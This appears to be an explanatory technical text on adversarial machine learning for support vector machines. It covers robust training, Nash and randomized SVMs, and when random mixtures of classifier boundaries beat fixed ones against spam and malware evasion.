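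Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits from 50 images of each digit, then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images. FDROP's error rate rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's. On Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, FDROP trained on only 50 emails did better than an ordinary SVM even with nothing deleted. But the test deletions were random, and K was chosen using held-out data with the same number of deletions, so these results are weak evidence about a spammer who picks which words to delete. FDROP also doesn't account for words that spammers add. Deleting both "cheap" and "pills" still leaves filter A's score at 0.5, which counts as spam, so the attack on filter A worked only because the spammer added "meeting".

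*Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2012) assumes that an attacker can raise or lower feature values, but only in malicious inputs. In its free-range model, the attacker can move each feature some fraction of the way to its lowest or highest possible value. In its restrained model, the attacker moves the input toward a target, such as the average legitimate input. The permitted fraction shrinks as the relative gap grows, because heavily disguised spam is assumed to sell less. For example, if a feature has value 3, its target is 1 and the model's penalty for large gaps is 0.5, the attacker can close up to 75% of the gap, lowering the feature to 1.5.

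To test the resulting SVMs, they moved every spam input part of the way toward a randomly chosen legitimate one. On a collection of 350,000 web pages, the accuracy of some of them was:

| Training method | No attack | 30% of the way | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary SVM | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% | 42.7% |
| Free-range, fraction 0.1 | 81.4% | 79.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 46.3% |
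| Free-range, fraction 0.7 | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Restrained, strength 0.5 | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% | 45.4% |

The restrained SVM lost about two points without an attack and gained about 13 at the halfway mark. Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained model loses nothing on this data without an attack, but their figures support this only for the mildest settings. At strength 0.9, its accuracy without an attack was 82.2%, against 87.1% for the ordinary SVM in the same runs. The gains on Spambase were similar. A free-range SVM with fraction 0.5 scored 80.4% when spam moved 70% of the way, against 68.0% for the ordinary SVM.

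Preparing for too strong an attacker can be worse than not preparing at all. The free-range SVM with fraction 0.7 has the same accuracy, 60.6%, in every column, as if it gave every page the same label. The others do even worse in the last column.

These tests moved spam without using the SVM's weights, so they do not measure the damage from an attacker who knows them.

### Attackers with goals of their own

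Both of these defenses assume that the attacker wants to hurt the classifier as much as possible. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, object that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. They treat filtering as a game in which each side has its own objective. The provider's objective penalizes misclassified messages and large weights. The sender's objective penalizes messages that fail to achieve the sender's aims, and changes to the messages, since heavy changes damage the content.

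The two sides choose at the same time, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The Nash SVM is the provider's choice at equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if both sides' losses are convex and smooth, their penalties are strongly convex, and their sets of possible choices are convex, closed and bounded. The ordinary hinge loss has a corner, so it is not smooth, and a Nash SVM that relies on this theorem must use a smoothed hinge loss instead.

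The equilibrium must also be unique, because if there are two and each side plays its half of a different one, both may incur arbitrarily high losses. Brückner and Scheffer published conditions for a unique equilibrium in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper gives a corrected theorem.

At an equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, the sender's choice is already the best reply to the provider's filter, so publishing the filter changes nothing as long as the assumed cost functions are right. A provider who has to move first may still do better with a filter chosen for that situation, and Brückner and colleagues recommend the Stackelberg game when the sender can inspect the filter.

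The main weakness is that the provider has to guess the sender's costs. The existence proof also does not cover a sender who simply maximizes the provider's hinge loss, because such a sender minimizes the negative of a convex function, which violates the convexity condition. That game may have no equilibrium in fixed choices, which is one reason to let the provider choose a boundary at random.

### Curved boundaries

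A kernel SVM is linear in a transformed space, and Xu and colleagues show that their equivalence also holds there if the attacker's moves are measured in that space. With the common Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), distinct training inputs are always separable, so the penalty gives only an upper limit on the worst case.

The kernel determines how far a change to an input moves its image in the transformed space. Changing an input by δ moves its image by √(2 − 2·exp(−‖δ‖²/(2σ²))), which is at most ‖δ‖/σ. A change of length at most ε therefore changes the score by at most ε‖w‖/σ, where ‖w‖ is now the length of w in the transformed space, and no change shorter than σ|f(x)|/‖w‖ can flip the label. The corresponding distance for a linear SVM is exact, but this one is only a lower bound because actual inputs map to just a thin, curved part of the transformed space. Training against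 the exact worst case would require searching for the best attack on each example, and the training problem would generally no longer be convex.

### From training examples to new inputs

Robust training controls the loss on the training examples, while an attacker starts from new ones. Xu and colleagues link the two by treating new inputs as disturbed copies of old ones. Suppose that all inputs come from the same source and lie in a bounded region. They pair each new input with an unused training input that has the same label and lies within distance c. As both sets grow, the share of inputs left without a partner goes to zero. A paired input's hinge loss exceeds its partner's by at most c‖w‖, so

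error rate on new inputs ≤ (average hinge loss in training) + c‖w‖ + (a term that goes to zero).

The same argument applies to evasion attacks. An attacked input lies within c + ε of its partner, so replacing c‖w‖ with (c + ε)‖w‖ gives an upper bound on the adversarial risk.

This result is about very large training sets. The proof divides the space into cells so small that any two inputs in the same cell are within c of each other, and requires more training examples than cells. For images with 784 pixels and c = 1, the cells have sides of 1/28, and there are 28⁷⁸⁴ of them for each label, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

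### When the classes are too close

The class-mean bound of Fawzi and colleagues limits every linear SVM, including those trained by these methods. A curved boundary can exceed that bound, but no boundary can protect two inputs of opposite classes that lie within 2ε of each other, because the attacker can move either one to their midpoint m.

At m, the hinge losses for the two labels add up to at least (1 − f(m)) + (1 + f(m)) = 2, whatever f is. A linear SVM with w = 0 and b = 0 has a loss of exactly 1 on each input, so no other SVM does better on such a pair.

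If every training example can be paired with one this close in the other class, robust training sets all the weights to zero and gives every input the same label. This probably explains why the web-page filter's accuracy stayed at 60.6%. Only the spam pages move in that model, so having legitimate pages within their reach is enough to produce this result.

Demontis and colleagues saw the same limit in Android malware. One of their simulated attackers did not know the detector's weights and made malware resemble harmless apps, starting with the features whose frequencies differed most. After many changes, the two groups had nearly the same features, and no learning method could have separated them well. They conclude that designers then need features that are harder to manipulate. They had tried a Sec-SVM that used only features from the app's manifest, the file that lists its components and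 permissions, because an attacker can add such features but not remove them. It detected significantly less malware than the other classifiers, even when the malware had not been altered to evade detection.

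## How is a distribution over SVM boundaries learned, and what did it achieve?

Training a randomized SVM produces an average weight vector and a measure of how much each weight varies around its average, whereas training a fixed SVM produces a single weight vector. More variation makes the boundary harder for an attacker to infer, but it also causes more of the sampled boundaries to misclassify ordinary inputs.

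### Gaussian weights

The easiest distribution to analyze is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. Every input gets an extra feature that always equals 1, so the constant b becomes one more weight and the score is w·x. The system then draws w from N(μ, Σ). Here μ is the vector of average weights, which defines the mean boundary. The covariance matrix Σ has the variance of each weight on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how the weights vary together.

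A weighted sum of jointly normal quantities is also normal. The score of a given input x therefore has a normal distribution with mean μ·x and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), called the spread below. A draw labels x correctly if y·w·x is positive, which happens with probability

P(correct) = Φ( y·μ·x / √(xᵀΣx) ),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For a spread of 1, this gives:

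| y times the average score | Mean boundary | Random draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | always correct | correct 97.7% of the time |
| 0.5 | always correct | correct 69.1% of the time |
| −0.5 | always wrong | correct 30.9% of the time |
| −2 | always wrong | correct 2.3% of the time |

A randomly drawn boundary misclassifies some inputs on the correct side of the mean boundary and correctly classifies some on the wrong side. If there were as many inputs at −0.5 as at 0.5, the gains and losses would cancel exactly. A well-trained classifier has more inputs on the correct side, so without an attacker randomness normally lowers its accuracy. When an attacker pushes inputs barely across the mean boundary, randomness raises accuracy instead, because almost half of the draws still classify those inputs correctly.

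An attacker who accounts for the spread will push the input further past the mean boundary. Moving it from that boundary to an average score of −2, where only 2.3% of draws catch it, takes an extra ℓ2 change of 2/‖μ‖. For any Σ, fewer than half of the draws catch a given input beyond the mean boundary, because Φ is below ½ for every negative number.

Suppose filter A's weights (2, 1 and −2) and its constant (0.5) are averages, and each value is drawn independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The message with "cheap" and "pills" then has an average score of 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5·√3 ≈ 0.87, so almost every draw stops it. The disguised version, which changes "cheap" to "che4p" and adds "meeting", has an average score of −0.5, and 28% of draws stop it. However, randomizing the weights also means that 1.7% of draws stop the legitimate message that contains only "meeting".

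### Choosing the spread

To limit this price, the designer can require that a share p of all draws label each training example correctly. By the formula above, this means

y·μ·x ≥ Φ⁻¹(p) · √(xᵀΣx).

The factor Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 for p = 95% and 2.33 for p = 99%. An ordinary SVM requires every example to score at least 1, but here the required score grows with the spread. An email with many words needs a higher score than a short one because the noise in each word's weight adds to the spread.

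If all the weights vary independently by the same amount, their standard deviation can be at most 0.64 for 95% of draws to label the "meeting" message correctly. At most 33% of draws then stop the disguised spam. A better choice is to put all the noise on "pills", a word that the legitimate message does not contain. With a standard deviation of 2.1 for that weight and none for the others, at least 95% of draws label both original messages correctly, and 41% stop the disguised spam. None of the spammer's other edits to one or two words gets past more of the draws. This is why it is worth learning the whole covariance matrix instead of adding the same noise to every weight.

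The learning problem can be convex. If Σ = AAᵀ, the spread is the length of Aᵀx, which is a convex function of A, so for p above ½ the requirement defines a convex set of pairs (μ, A). The designer can then favor a wider distribution by rewarding a larger log det A, which is concave when A is symmetric and positive definite. A penalty on ‖μ‖² is also necessary, because doubling both μ and A increases the determinant without changing any label.

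If a feature, such as a word, never occurs in the training examples, its weight can vary enormously without breaking the requirement. A spammer could add such words to a message to increase the spread of its score, which would pull the chance of detection down toward ½ even if the average score stayed positive. The designer therefore also has to cap the variance of each weight.

### Hiding the boundary from reverse engineering

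*Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering* (Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang, 2014) addresses attackers who reconstruct a boundary from the answers to their queries. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also developed a query method, described in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), that recovers the weights of a fixed linear classifier to within ε. It uses about 2d·log(1/ε) queries, which grows only in proportion to the number of features d.

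According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), the 2014 defense adds Gaussian noise to the SVM's weight vector, with a covariance matrix that makes the sampled weight vectors as varied as possible while keeping accuracy high. Finding this matrix is a convex optimization problem.

In the experiments, the weights that attackers reconstructed deviated significantly from the mean weights. But the attackers' success rate at evading the classifier fell only modestly, on some data sets from 80% to 65%. Miller and colleagues object that a deviation in the weights doesn't show that the attacker failed to learn a good classifier. The randomly drawn boundaries remain accurate, so they still give the attacker mostly correct labels to learn from.

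High-dimensional geometry helps explain why weights that vary so much between draws give so little protection against attacks. Suppose an SVM over 784 pixels has a mean weight vector μ of length 1, and each weight has independent noise with standard deviation 1/28. The noise vector then typically has length √784/28 = 1, the same as μ, and is almost perpendicular to μ, so a typical draw points about 45° away from μ. But for an image of length 10 with an average score of 1.4, the standard deviation of the score across draws is only about 0.36, and only about one draw in 20,000 mislabels the image.

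Suppose an attacker has reconstructed one of these draws and uses it to attack the image while the system applies another. The two draws have only μ in common and point about 60° apart. Reaching the second draw's boundary takes a change of about 2.0 along the first draw's weights, compared with 1.4 along μ. The noise therefore makes the required change about 40% larger, which stops attackers limited to small changes but not those who can make somewhat larger ones.

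The noise also makes the SVM easier to attack than the fixed mean SVM if the attacker knows which weight vector was drawn. It lengthens that vector by a factor of about √2 without raising the image's average score, so the drawn boundary is typically only 1.0 away from the image, closer than the mean boundary.

Chen, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Randomizing SVM Against Adversarial Attacks Under Uncertainty*, also learn a distribution over classifiers and extend the approach to uncertain attacks. They report better resistance with high accuracy, especially when no hyperplane separates the classes. The error curve for Gaussian weights suggests why randomness might help with such data. Every boundary, including the mean boundary, misclassifies some training examples, and a random draw can correctly classify some of those near the mean boundary. But the same draws also misclassify some examples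 that the mean boundary classifies correctly, so inseparable data alone do not guarantee a gain.

### A game between two random players

*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) lets both the classifier and the attacker randomize. Malware writers already do this by inserting random strings into their code, and spammers do it by adding random dictionary words. For randomizing the classifier, the paper draws on earlier work which found that an attacker who is unsure of the classifier must change an input more to keep the same expected chance of evasion.

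Their starting point is the game behind the Nash SVM of Brückner and colleagues. For a linear SVM, the costs of its two players, a learner and an attacker, are

learner's cost = (ρ_l/2)‖w‖² + sum of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)),

attacker's cost = (ρ_d/2) · (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) + sum of max(0, 1 + y·f(x)).

Here x̂ is an original training input, x is the altered version, and ‖w‖ excludes b. The learner minimizes the ordinary SVM objective on the altered data. The attacker's objective penalizes changes to inputs and every input that the classifier still labels correctly or mislabels by too small a margin. The constants ρ_l and ρ_d set the strength of the penalties on large weights and large changes, respectively.

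Filter A shows how ρ_d replaces a perturbation budget. The spam message scores 3.5, so the attacker's loss on it is 4.5 before any change. If fractional changes are allowed, moving the message a distance t along the weights lowers the score by 3t and adds a penalty of ρ_d·t²/2. With ρ_d = 1, the attacker moves it by 1.5, to a score of −1, and stops there because the loss has reached zero. With ρ_d = 10, the best move is only 0.3, which leaves the score at 2.6, so the filter still catches the message.

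In the randomized game, the players choose normal distributions instead of fixed values. The learner picks a mean and a standard deviation for every weight and for b, and the attacker picks them for every feature of every training input. All draws are independent, and each player minimizes the expected value of its own objective function. For 1,000 images with 784 pixels each, the learner sets 1,570 numbers and the attacker sets about 1.6 million.

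### Does the game have a solution?

As in the earlier game, a solution is a Nash equilibrium. A theorem by Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan guarantees at least one if the costs are continuous, each player's cost is quasi-convex in its own strategy, and the sets of strategies are convex, closed and bounded. (A function is quasi-convex if the points where it stays below any given level form a convex set. Every convex function qualifies.)

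The condition holds for the learner because each random weight can be written as its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal number z. For any fixed z, the weight is linear in the mean and the standard deviation, so the SVM cost is convex in them. Averaging over z preserves convexity. The same argument works for the attacker, because max(0, 1 + y·f(x)) is convex in x. Limits on all the means and standard deviations bound the strategy sets.

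Rota Bulò and colleagues also extend the game to kernel SVMs, where an equilibrium still exists if the attacker moves inputs in the transformed space. If the attacker moves the original inputs instead, quasi-convexity fails for many kernels, so the existence theorem no longer applies.

Uniqueness is harder to prove because the SVM does not penalize b. Even an ordinary SVM can have several optimal values of b. For example, if the training set is two identical inputs with opposite labels, the best w is zero, and any b between −1 and 1 gives the same total loss, (1 − b) + (1 + b) = 2. Fixing b at zero, as Brückner and colleagues did, or adding a small penalty on b² would close this gap in the proof.

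Either change would still leave a second condition. The curvature of the learner's cost function times the curvature of the attacker's must exceed a number that measures how strongly their choices interact. Raising ρ_l or ρ_d can satisfy this condition, but Rota Bulò and colleagues choose not to, since a large ρ_d makes the simulated attacker less aggressive and a large ρ_l restricts the learner. They expect uniqueness to hold under mild assumptions anyway, because an SVM rarely has more than one solution.

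The existence of multiple equilibria is a weaker objection if the game is only a training method. A real spammer need not play an equilibrium strategy, and the designer can test the trained classifier against the attacks that seem likely.

### Computing the equilibrium

The expected hinge loss is difficult to compute because both the weights and the inputs are random. Each term wⱼxⱼ in the score is a product of two normal variables, and such a product is not normal. But a sum of many such terms is often close to normal, by the same reasoning as the central limit theorem. Rota Bulò and colleagues therefore treat the quantity s = 1 − y·f(x) as normal, with

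mean m = 1 − y·(μ_w·μ_x + μ_b),

variance v² = σ_w²·(σ_x² + μ_x²) + μ_w²·σ_x² + σ_b².

The subscripts w, x and b mark the means and standard deviations of the weights, the input and the constant, and squaring a vector means squaring each entry. The expected hinge loss is then

v·φ(m/v) + m·Φ(m/v),

where φ is the standard normal density. If the input is fixed and only the weights vary, the formula is exact. If both vary, it needs many features and is more trustworthy for images with 784 pixels than for the 114 keywords in the malware test below.

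The formula is smooth as long as v is positive, so the noise rounds off the corner of the hinge loss.

If both players simply stepped downhill on their own costs at the same time, they could circle an equilibrium without reaching it. The extragradient algorithm looks one step ahead to prevent this:

1. Start with random strategies within the permitted limits.
2. Compute the gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own strategy. Take a trial step against these gradients, moving any value that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest allowed one.
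3. Shorten the trial step until the gradients at its end still point sufficiently in the expected direction.
4. Return to the starting point and take the actual step, using the gradients from the end of the trial step.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the strategies hardly change.

The proof of convergence requires the combined gradients to be monotone, meaning that between any two pairs of strategies, the change in the gradients must have a nonnegative inner product with the change in the strategies. Rota Bulò and colleagues write that this follows from the conditions for existence, but in general it does not, so convergence depends on further conditions. For example, if two players choose numbers u and v and both minimize u·v, each player's objective is linear in their own number, but the gradients are not monotone.

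### Tests on digits, spam and malware

Rota Bulò and colleagues compared their classifier with three fixed classifiers: an ordinary linear SVM, the Nash SVM, and the invariant SVM, which extends Globerson and Roweis's method to added and rescaled features. They measured the share of malicious inputs each classifier detected when it wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

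The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. For unrestricted features, the attacker used the distance formula's solution, a step of the full permitted length along the weight vector. For images, the attacker also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. For spam, the attacker added "good" words and removed "bad" ones, choosing those with the largest absolute weights. For PDF files, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing objects from a malicious file may disable it.

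The data were:

- **Digits.** MNIST images of 1 against 3 and of 6 against 7, with 1,000 training images for each pair and about 1,000 test images per digit.
- **Spam.** The TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 emails, described by the presence or absence of 1,000 words. They trained on 1,000 of the first 5,000 emails and tested on about 2,000 of the next 5,000, so the test emails were newer.
- **Malware.** 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files, described by 114 keywords, again with training on earlier files and testing on later ones.

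Without an attack, all four classifiers detected nearly 100% of the malicious class on the digits and performed about equally well on spam. Under attack, the randomized SVM did about as well as the Nash SVM on the digits 1 against 3, and both beat the ordinary SVM. On 6 against 7, the randomized SVM matched the invariant SVM, which was more robust than the Nash SVM.

The randomized SVM's advantage over the Nash SVM was clearest on the security data. On spam, only the randomized and invariant SVMs improved on the ordinary one. On PDF malware, the same two were significantly more robust than the ordinary and Nash SVMs, but detected slightly less malware when there was no attack. Rota Bulò and colleagues conclude that their method may be more robust than the others, but when discussing the individual tests, they don't describe a clear advantage over the invariant SVM, which is a fixed classifier.

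They also emphasize that the classifiers held up against attacks other than the ones assumed in training. The test attacker does differ from the training one, with a hard limit on its changes instead of a penalty for each change. However, they chose every classifier's settings by its average detection rate across all attack strengths on a validation set, which favored settings that resisted the test attack. The randomized SVM had three settings to tune (ρ_l, ρ_d and a limit on the average weights), while the ordinary SVM had one.

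### Did randomness cause the gain?

The attack formula uses one known weight vector, so the simulated attacker always knew which boundary would classify the input. The main reason to randomize a classifier is to hide this from the attacker, and these tests did not measure the benefit of doing so.

Rota Bulò and colleagues also allowed the weights to vary only a little, limiting the variance of each to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, or a standard deviation between 0.001 and about 0.032. For an email that contains 100 of the 1,000 words, the score then has a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.32. At the lower limit, nearly every draw of the weights gives the email the same label unless its average score is within about 0.03 of zero.

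The cost functions push the variance to this lower limit. The hinge loss is convex, so its average over random draws is never below its value at the average score. Suppose positive scores are correct and the scores have a standard deviation of 1. For inputs with average scores of 2, 0.5 and −0.5, the expected hinge losses are 0.08, 0.70 and 1.53, compared with 0, 0.5 and 1.5 without randomness. At −0.5, the expected loss rises even though randomness puts 30.9% of inputs on the correct side. The expected penalty on large weights, (ρ_l/2)(‖μ_w‖² + ‖σ_w‖²), also rises with the variance.

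So the learner can always lower its cost function by reducing the noise, whatever the attacker does. The same is true of the attacker, whose cost function is also convex in its own choices. In the gradient formulas of Rota Bulò and colleagues, the derivative with respect to every standard deviation is positive. At an equilibrium, both players therefore use the smallest variance allowed, which is 10⁻⁶ for each weight and 10⁻³ for each feature of an altered input. If the algorithm reached an equilibrium, the randomized SVM was almost a fixed classifier.

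The attacker's minimum noise still affects training, because it adds 10⁻³·‖μ_w‖² to the variance of s. For an example exactly on the margin, ignoring the much smaller noise in the weights, this raises the expected hinge loss by about 0.013·‖μ_w‖, the same increase as in robust training with an ℓ2 budget of 0.013. That budget is tiny compared with the changes of 2.5 and 5 in the paper's pictures of altered digits, so the noise alone can hardly account for the robustness.

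Rota Bulò and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that training against an attacker makes the boundary enclose the legitimate class more tightly, so a malicious input has to closely resemble legitimate ones to get through. In their two-dimensional illustration, the linear boundary shifts toward the legitimate class, while a curved one wraps around it. The tighter boundary also causes more false alarms.

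However, a shift alone cannot explain the test results. The tests measured detection at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, and the legitimate inputs determine the threshold that gives this rate. Shifting a linear boundary without turning it therefore leaves the detection rate unchanged, so any gain must come from the direction of the weight vector.

Their other explanation does concern direction. The randomized and invariant SVMs spread their weights more evenly over the words than the ordinary and Nash SVMs did, so a spammer had to change more words to lower the score by the same amount.

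A limit on the weights during training may explain this evenness. Rota Bulò and colleagues kept every average weight between −W and W, and chose W from 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1 to maximize robustness on the validation set. The fixed Sec-SVM gets its even weights from the same kind of limit, without any randomness. The ordinary SVM in the 2016 tests had no such limit.

Rota Bulò and colleagues leave open how the randomized SVM's robustness relates to the probability distributions. A direct test would train the same classifier with the same limit W on the weights and the same simulated attacker, but without noise in the weights. If this classifier resisted the attacks equally well, the weight limit and simulated attacks would explain the gain in robustness. A second test would give the randomized SVM a much larger variance and hide the sampled weights from the attacker. This would measure the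 benefit of secrecy, which the original tests left out.

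## Can a random choice of boundaries beat every fixed one?

A mixture of hyperplanes can have a lower adversarial risk than any single hyperplane. However, for any randomized two-class classifier, some fixed classifier has an adversarial risk at least as low, though its boundary may have corners or curves. Both results assume that the attacker has a perturbation budget and incurs no penalty for changes within it. If every change to an input is penalized, a mixture can beat all fixed classifiers.

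### Randomizing a threshold

Suppose inputs have a single feature. Negative inputs lie at 0 and positive inputs at 1, the two are equally common, and the attacker's budget is 0.6. A boundary is then a threshold, and the classifier labels inputs at or above it as positive.

A maximum-margin SVM puts the threshold at 0.5. The attacker can raise the negative input to 0.6 and lower the positive one to 0.4, so the SVM misclassifies both and its adversarial risk is 1. With a threshold of 0.3, the attacker can still get the negative input misclassified but cannot lower the positive one below 0.4, so the risk is ½. A threshold of 0.7 also has a risk of ½, because the attacker can get only the positive input misclassified.

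A coin toss can instead choose between the boundaries 0.3 and 0.7 for each prediction. Raising the negative input to 0.6 causes an error only if the boundary is 0.3, and lowering the positive input to 0.4 causes one only if it is 0.7. Each attack succeeds half the time, so the risk is still ½, but it is now split equally between the classes. No classifier can do better, because the two inputs are less than 2ε apart and the attacker can move both to 0.5.

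The coin toss has half the risk of the maximum-margin SVM, but all of that improvement comes from moving the threshold rather than from randomness.

The same is true in any number of dimensions if only b is random, because all the hyperplanes then share the same w. A single step along w or against it fools every hyperplane that any permitted change could fool. The mixture's risk is therefore the average of its members' risks, and the best member does at least as well as the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues generalized this example to parallel curved boundaries in 2023.

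### Three lines around a point

Boundaries that point in different directions can do better. In one example, a positive input of weight 2 is at the origin, and three negative inputs of weight 1 each are at distance 3.3 from it, at angles of 90°, 210° and 330°. The total weight is 5 and the ℓ2 budget is 1.

Any line labels an input negative when u·x > c, for some unit vector u and some number c. To protect the positive input, c must be at least 1. To protect a negative input n as well, u·n − 1 must be greater than c, so u·n must be greater than 2. Protecting two negative inputs n and n′ would require u·(n + n′) to be greater than 4, but n + n′ has a length of only 3.3. A line that protects the positive input therefore fails to protect at least two negative ones, which have a total weight of 2. The positive input also has a weight of 2, so every line has a risk of at least 2/5. A line with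 u at 90° and c = 1.5 has a risk of exactly 2/5.

Take three lines with unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ at 30°, 150° and 270°. Line j labels an input negative when u_j·x > 0.6. Each u_j points between two of the negative inputs, for which u_j·x is 3.3 · cos 60° = 1.65. An attack can lower this to 0.65 at worst, so the line still labels both correctly. The third negative input lies on the opposite side, and the line mislabels it even without an attack. The positive input is only 0.6 from the line, so an attacker can push it across. The inputs that each line mislabels under attack have a total weight of 3, so its risk is 3/5, which is worse than that of the best single line.

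Drawing one of the three lines at random, with probability 1/3 each, gives a lower risk:

- **Positive input.** To fool lines i and j with the same change, the attacker needs (u_i + u_j)·x > 1.2. But u_i + u_j has length 1, and x can be at most 1 from the origin. The attacker can fool only one line at a time, so the loss is 1/3.
- **Negative inputs.** Two lines protect each of them and one always mislabels it, so the loss is again 1/3.

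The mixture's risk is (2 · 1/3 + 3 · 1/3)/5 = 1/3, which is lower than the best line's risk of 2/5. But a majority vote of the same three lines has a risk of 0, because wherever the attacker moves the positive input, at least two of the three lines label it correctly, and the same is true of every negative input.

No mixture of lines can match the vote on these data. The positive input lies in the middle of the triangle formed by the negative ones, so any line that correctly labels all three negative inputs mislabels the positive one. Every line therefore mislabels inputs with a total weight of at least 1 even without an attack, so every mixture of lines has a risk of at least 1/5.

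### Why some fixed rule is at least as good

Let p(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn boundary labels x positive. For any number t between 0 and 1, let h_t be the fixed rule that labels x positive if p(x) > t. The rule with t = ½ is the majority vote.

For a negative input, let M be the largest value of p that the attacker can reach within the budget. The mixture's loss on this input is M. The attacker can make the rule h_t misclassify the input when t < M, which is true for a fraction M of thresholds between 0 and 1.

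For a positive input, let m be the smallest value of p that the attacker can reach. The mixture's loss is 1 − m. The attacker can make the rule h_t misclassify the input when t ≥ m, which is true for a share 1 − m of all thresholds.

In both cases, the mixture's loss equals the average loss of the fixed rules over all t. Averaging over the inputs gives

R_ε(μ) = average over t from 0 to 1 of R_ε(h_t).

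The rules cannot all have a higher risk than their average, so at least one does as well as the mixture or better. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved this theorem and state the equality for any p that is continuous or takes finitely many values. This covers both finite mixtures and random weights with a probability density.

The three lines give three different rules:

| Threshold t | Inputs that the rule labels positive | Weight lost under attack |
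| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1/3 | all inputs | 3 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | those that at least two lines label positive | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | those that all three lines label positive | 2 |

The rule in the first row labels everything positive. Because u₁, u₂ and u₃ add up to zero, the three values u_j·x cannot all exceed 0.6, so at least one line labels each point positive. The three losses average (3 + 0 + 2)/3 = 5/3, and dividing by the total weight of 5 gives the mixture's risk, 1/3.

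The spam filters A and B follow the same pattern. Choosing between them by coin toss lets the best disguised version of "cheap pills" through half the time. A rule that stops a message if either filter flags it never lets this message through, while a rule that requires both flags can always be beaten. The losses of these two rules, 0 and 1, average ½, which is the same as the loss from the coin toss.

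The theorem does not single out the majority vote, which can do worse than the mixture. If an attacker can always move a positive input to a point that two of three equally likely lines mislabel, the mixture misclassifies it with probability 2/3 and the vote misclassifies it every time. The vote's risk is at most twice the mixture's, because an attack on the vote succeeds only where the mixture is wrong with probability at least 1/2. To find the best rule for a mixture of M boundaries, the designer has to compare only M rules if the boundaries are equally likely, but up to 2^M if they are not.

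For the Gaussian weights of the previous section, the rules have a formula. With the constant included as a weight, h_t labels x positive when

μ·x > Φ⁻¹(t) · √(xᵀΣx).

At t = ½ the right-hand side is zero, so the rule uses the mean boundary. For other values of t the boundary is generally curved, because the spread of the score depends on x. A designer can apply any of these rules without drawing random weights.

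### When the fixed rule stays in the same family

Whether the better fixed rule is linear depends on the shape of the regions that the members label positive. For a finite mixture, the positive region of h_t is a union of intersections of the members' positive regions. For example, the majority vote of three lines labels an input positive if it lies in the overlap of any two of their positive regions.

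Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that finite mixtures never help if the family is closed under unions and intersections, meaning that the union or overlap of any two members' positive regions is also the positive region of a member. Thresholds on one feature meet this condition, as do parallel hyperplanes whose positive sides face the same way. Hyperplanes with different directions do not, because the overlap of their positive sides is a wedge.

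The wedge can require more computation than a mixture, because the system may have to evaluate every member for each prediction, whereas a mixture evaluates only the one it draws. Complex rules can also need more training data, and the 2023 paper leaves open how much more complex the threshold rules are than the original classifiers.

Theory from a related field gives slight support to mixtures. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies people who alter their own data to get a favorable decision. It bounds the gap between a learned mixture's loss on training data and on new data, using only the complexity of the individual classifiers. The bound has the same form for a fixed classifier, so allowing mixtures does not by itself require more data. The result does not automatically apply to an attacker with a norm budget, who has different aims.

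### Which mixtures gain

The three lines work well together because the attacker can fool each of them with the positive input but needs a different change each time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure this with the matching penny gap, named after a game in which one player wins if two hidden coins match and the other wins if they differ. For a given input, the gap is

(share of draws that the attacker can fool, choosing a change for each draw) − (largest share that a single change can fool).

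They prove that a mixture's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap over the inputs. The gap for the positive input among the three lines is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The gap is zero for the negative inputs, because only one line fails on each. The positive input makes up 2/5 of the total weight, so the average gap is 4/15, and the mixture's risk is 3/5 − 4/15 = 1/3.

A mixture therefore beats the best classifier in a family exactly when its average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and that classifier's risk. Here the difference is 3/5 − 2/5 = 3/15, just below the gap of 4/15. The members don't have to be good individually, but the worse they are, the larger the gap must be.

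For two classifiers with adversarial risks η₁ and η₂, the condition is simpler. Let r be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. If the system draws the first classifier with probability q, the risk is

q·η₁ + (1 − q)·η₂ − min(q, 1 − q)·r.

This is linear in q on each side of ½, so either a fair coin toss or one of the two classifiers alone is optimal. The coin toss beats both when r is greater than |η₁ − η₂|. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved this condition in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* and advise designers to make the two risks nearly equal. Even then, if either classifier fails on an input, a fair coin toss fails on it at least half the time, so its risk is at least half that of the worse classifier.

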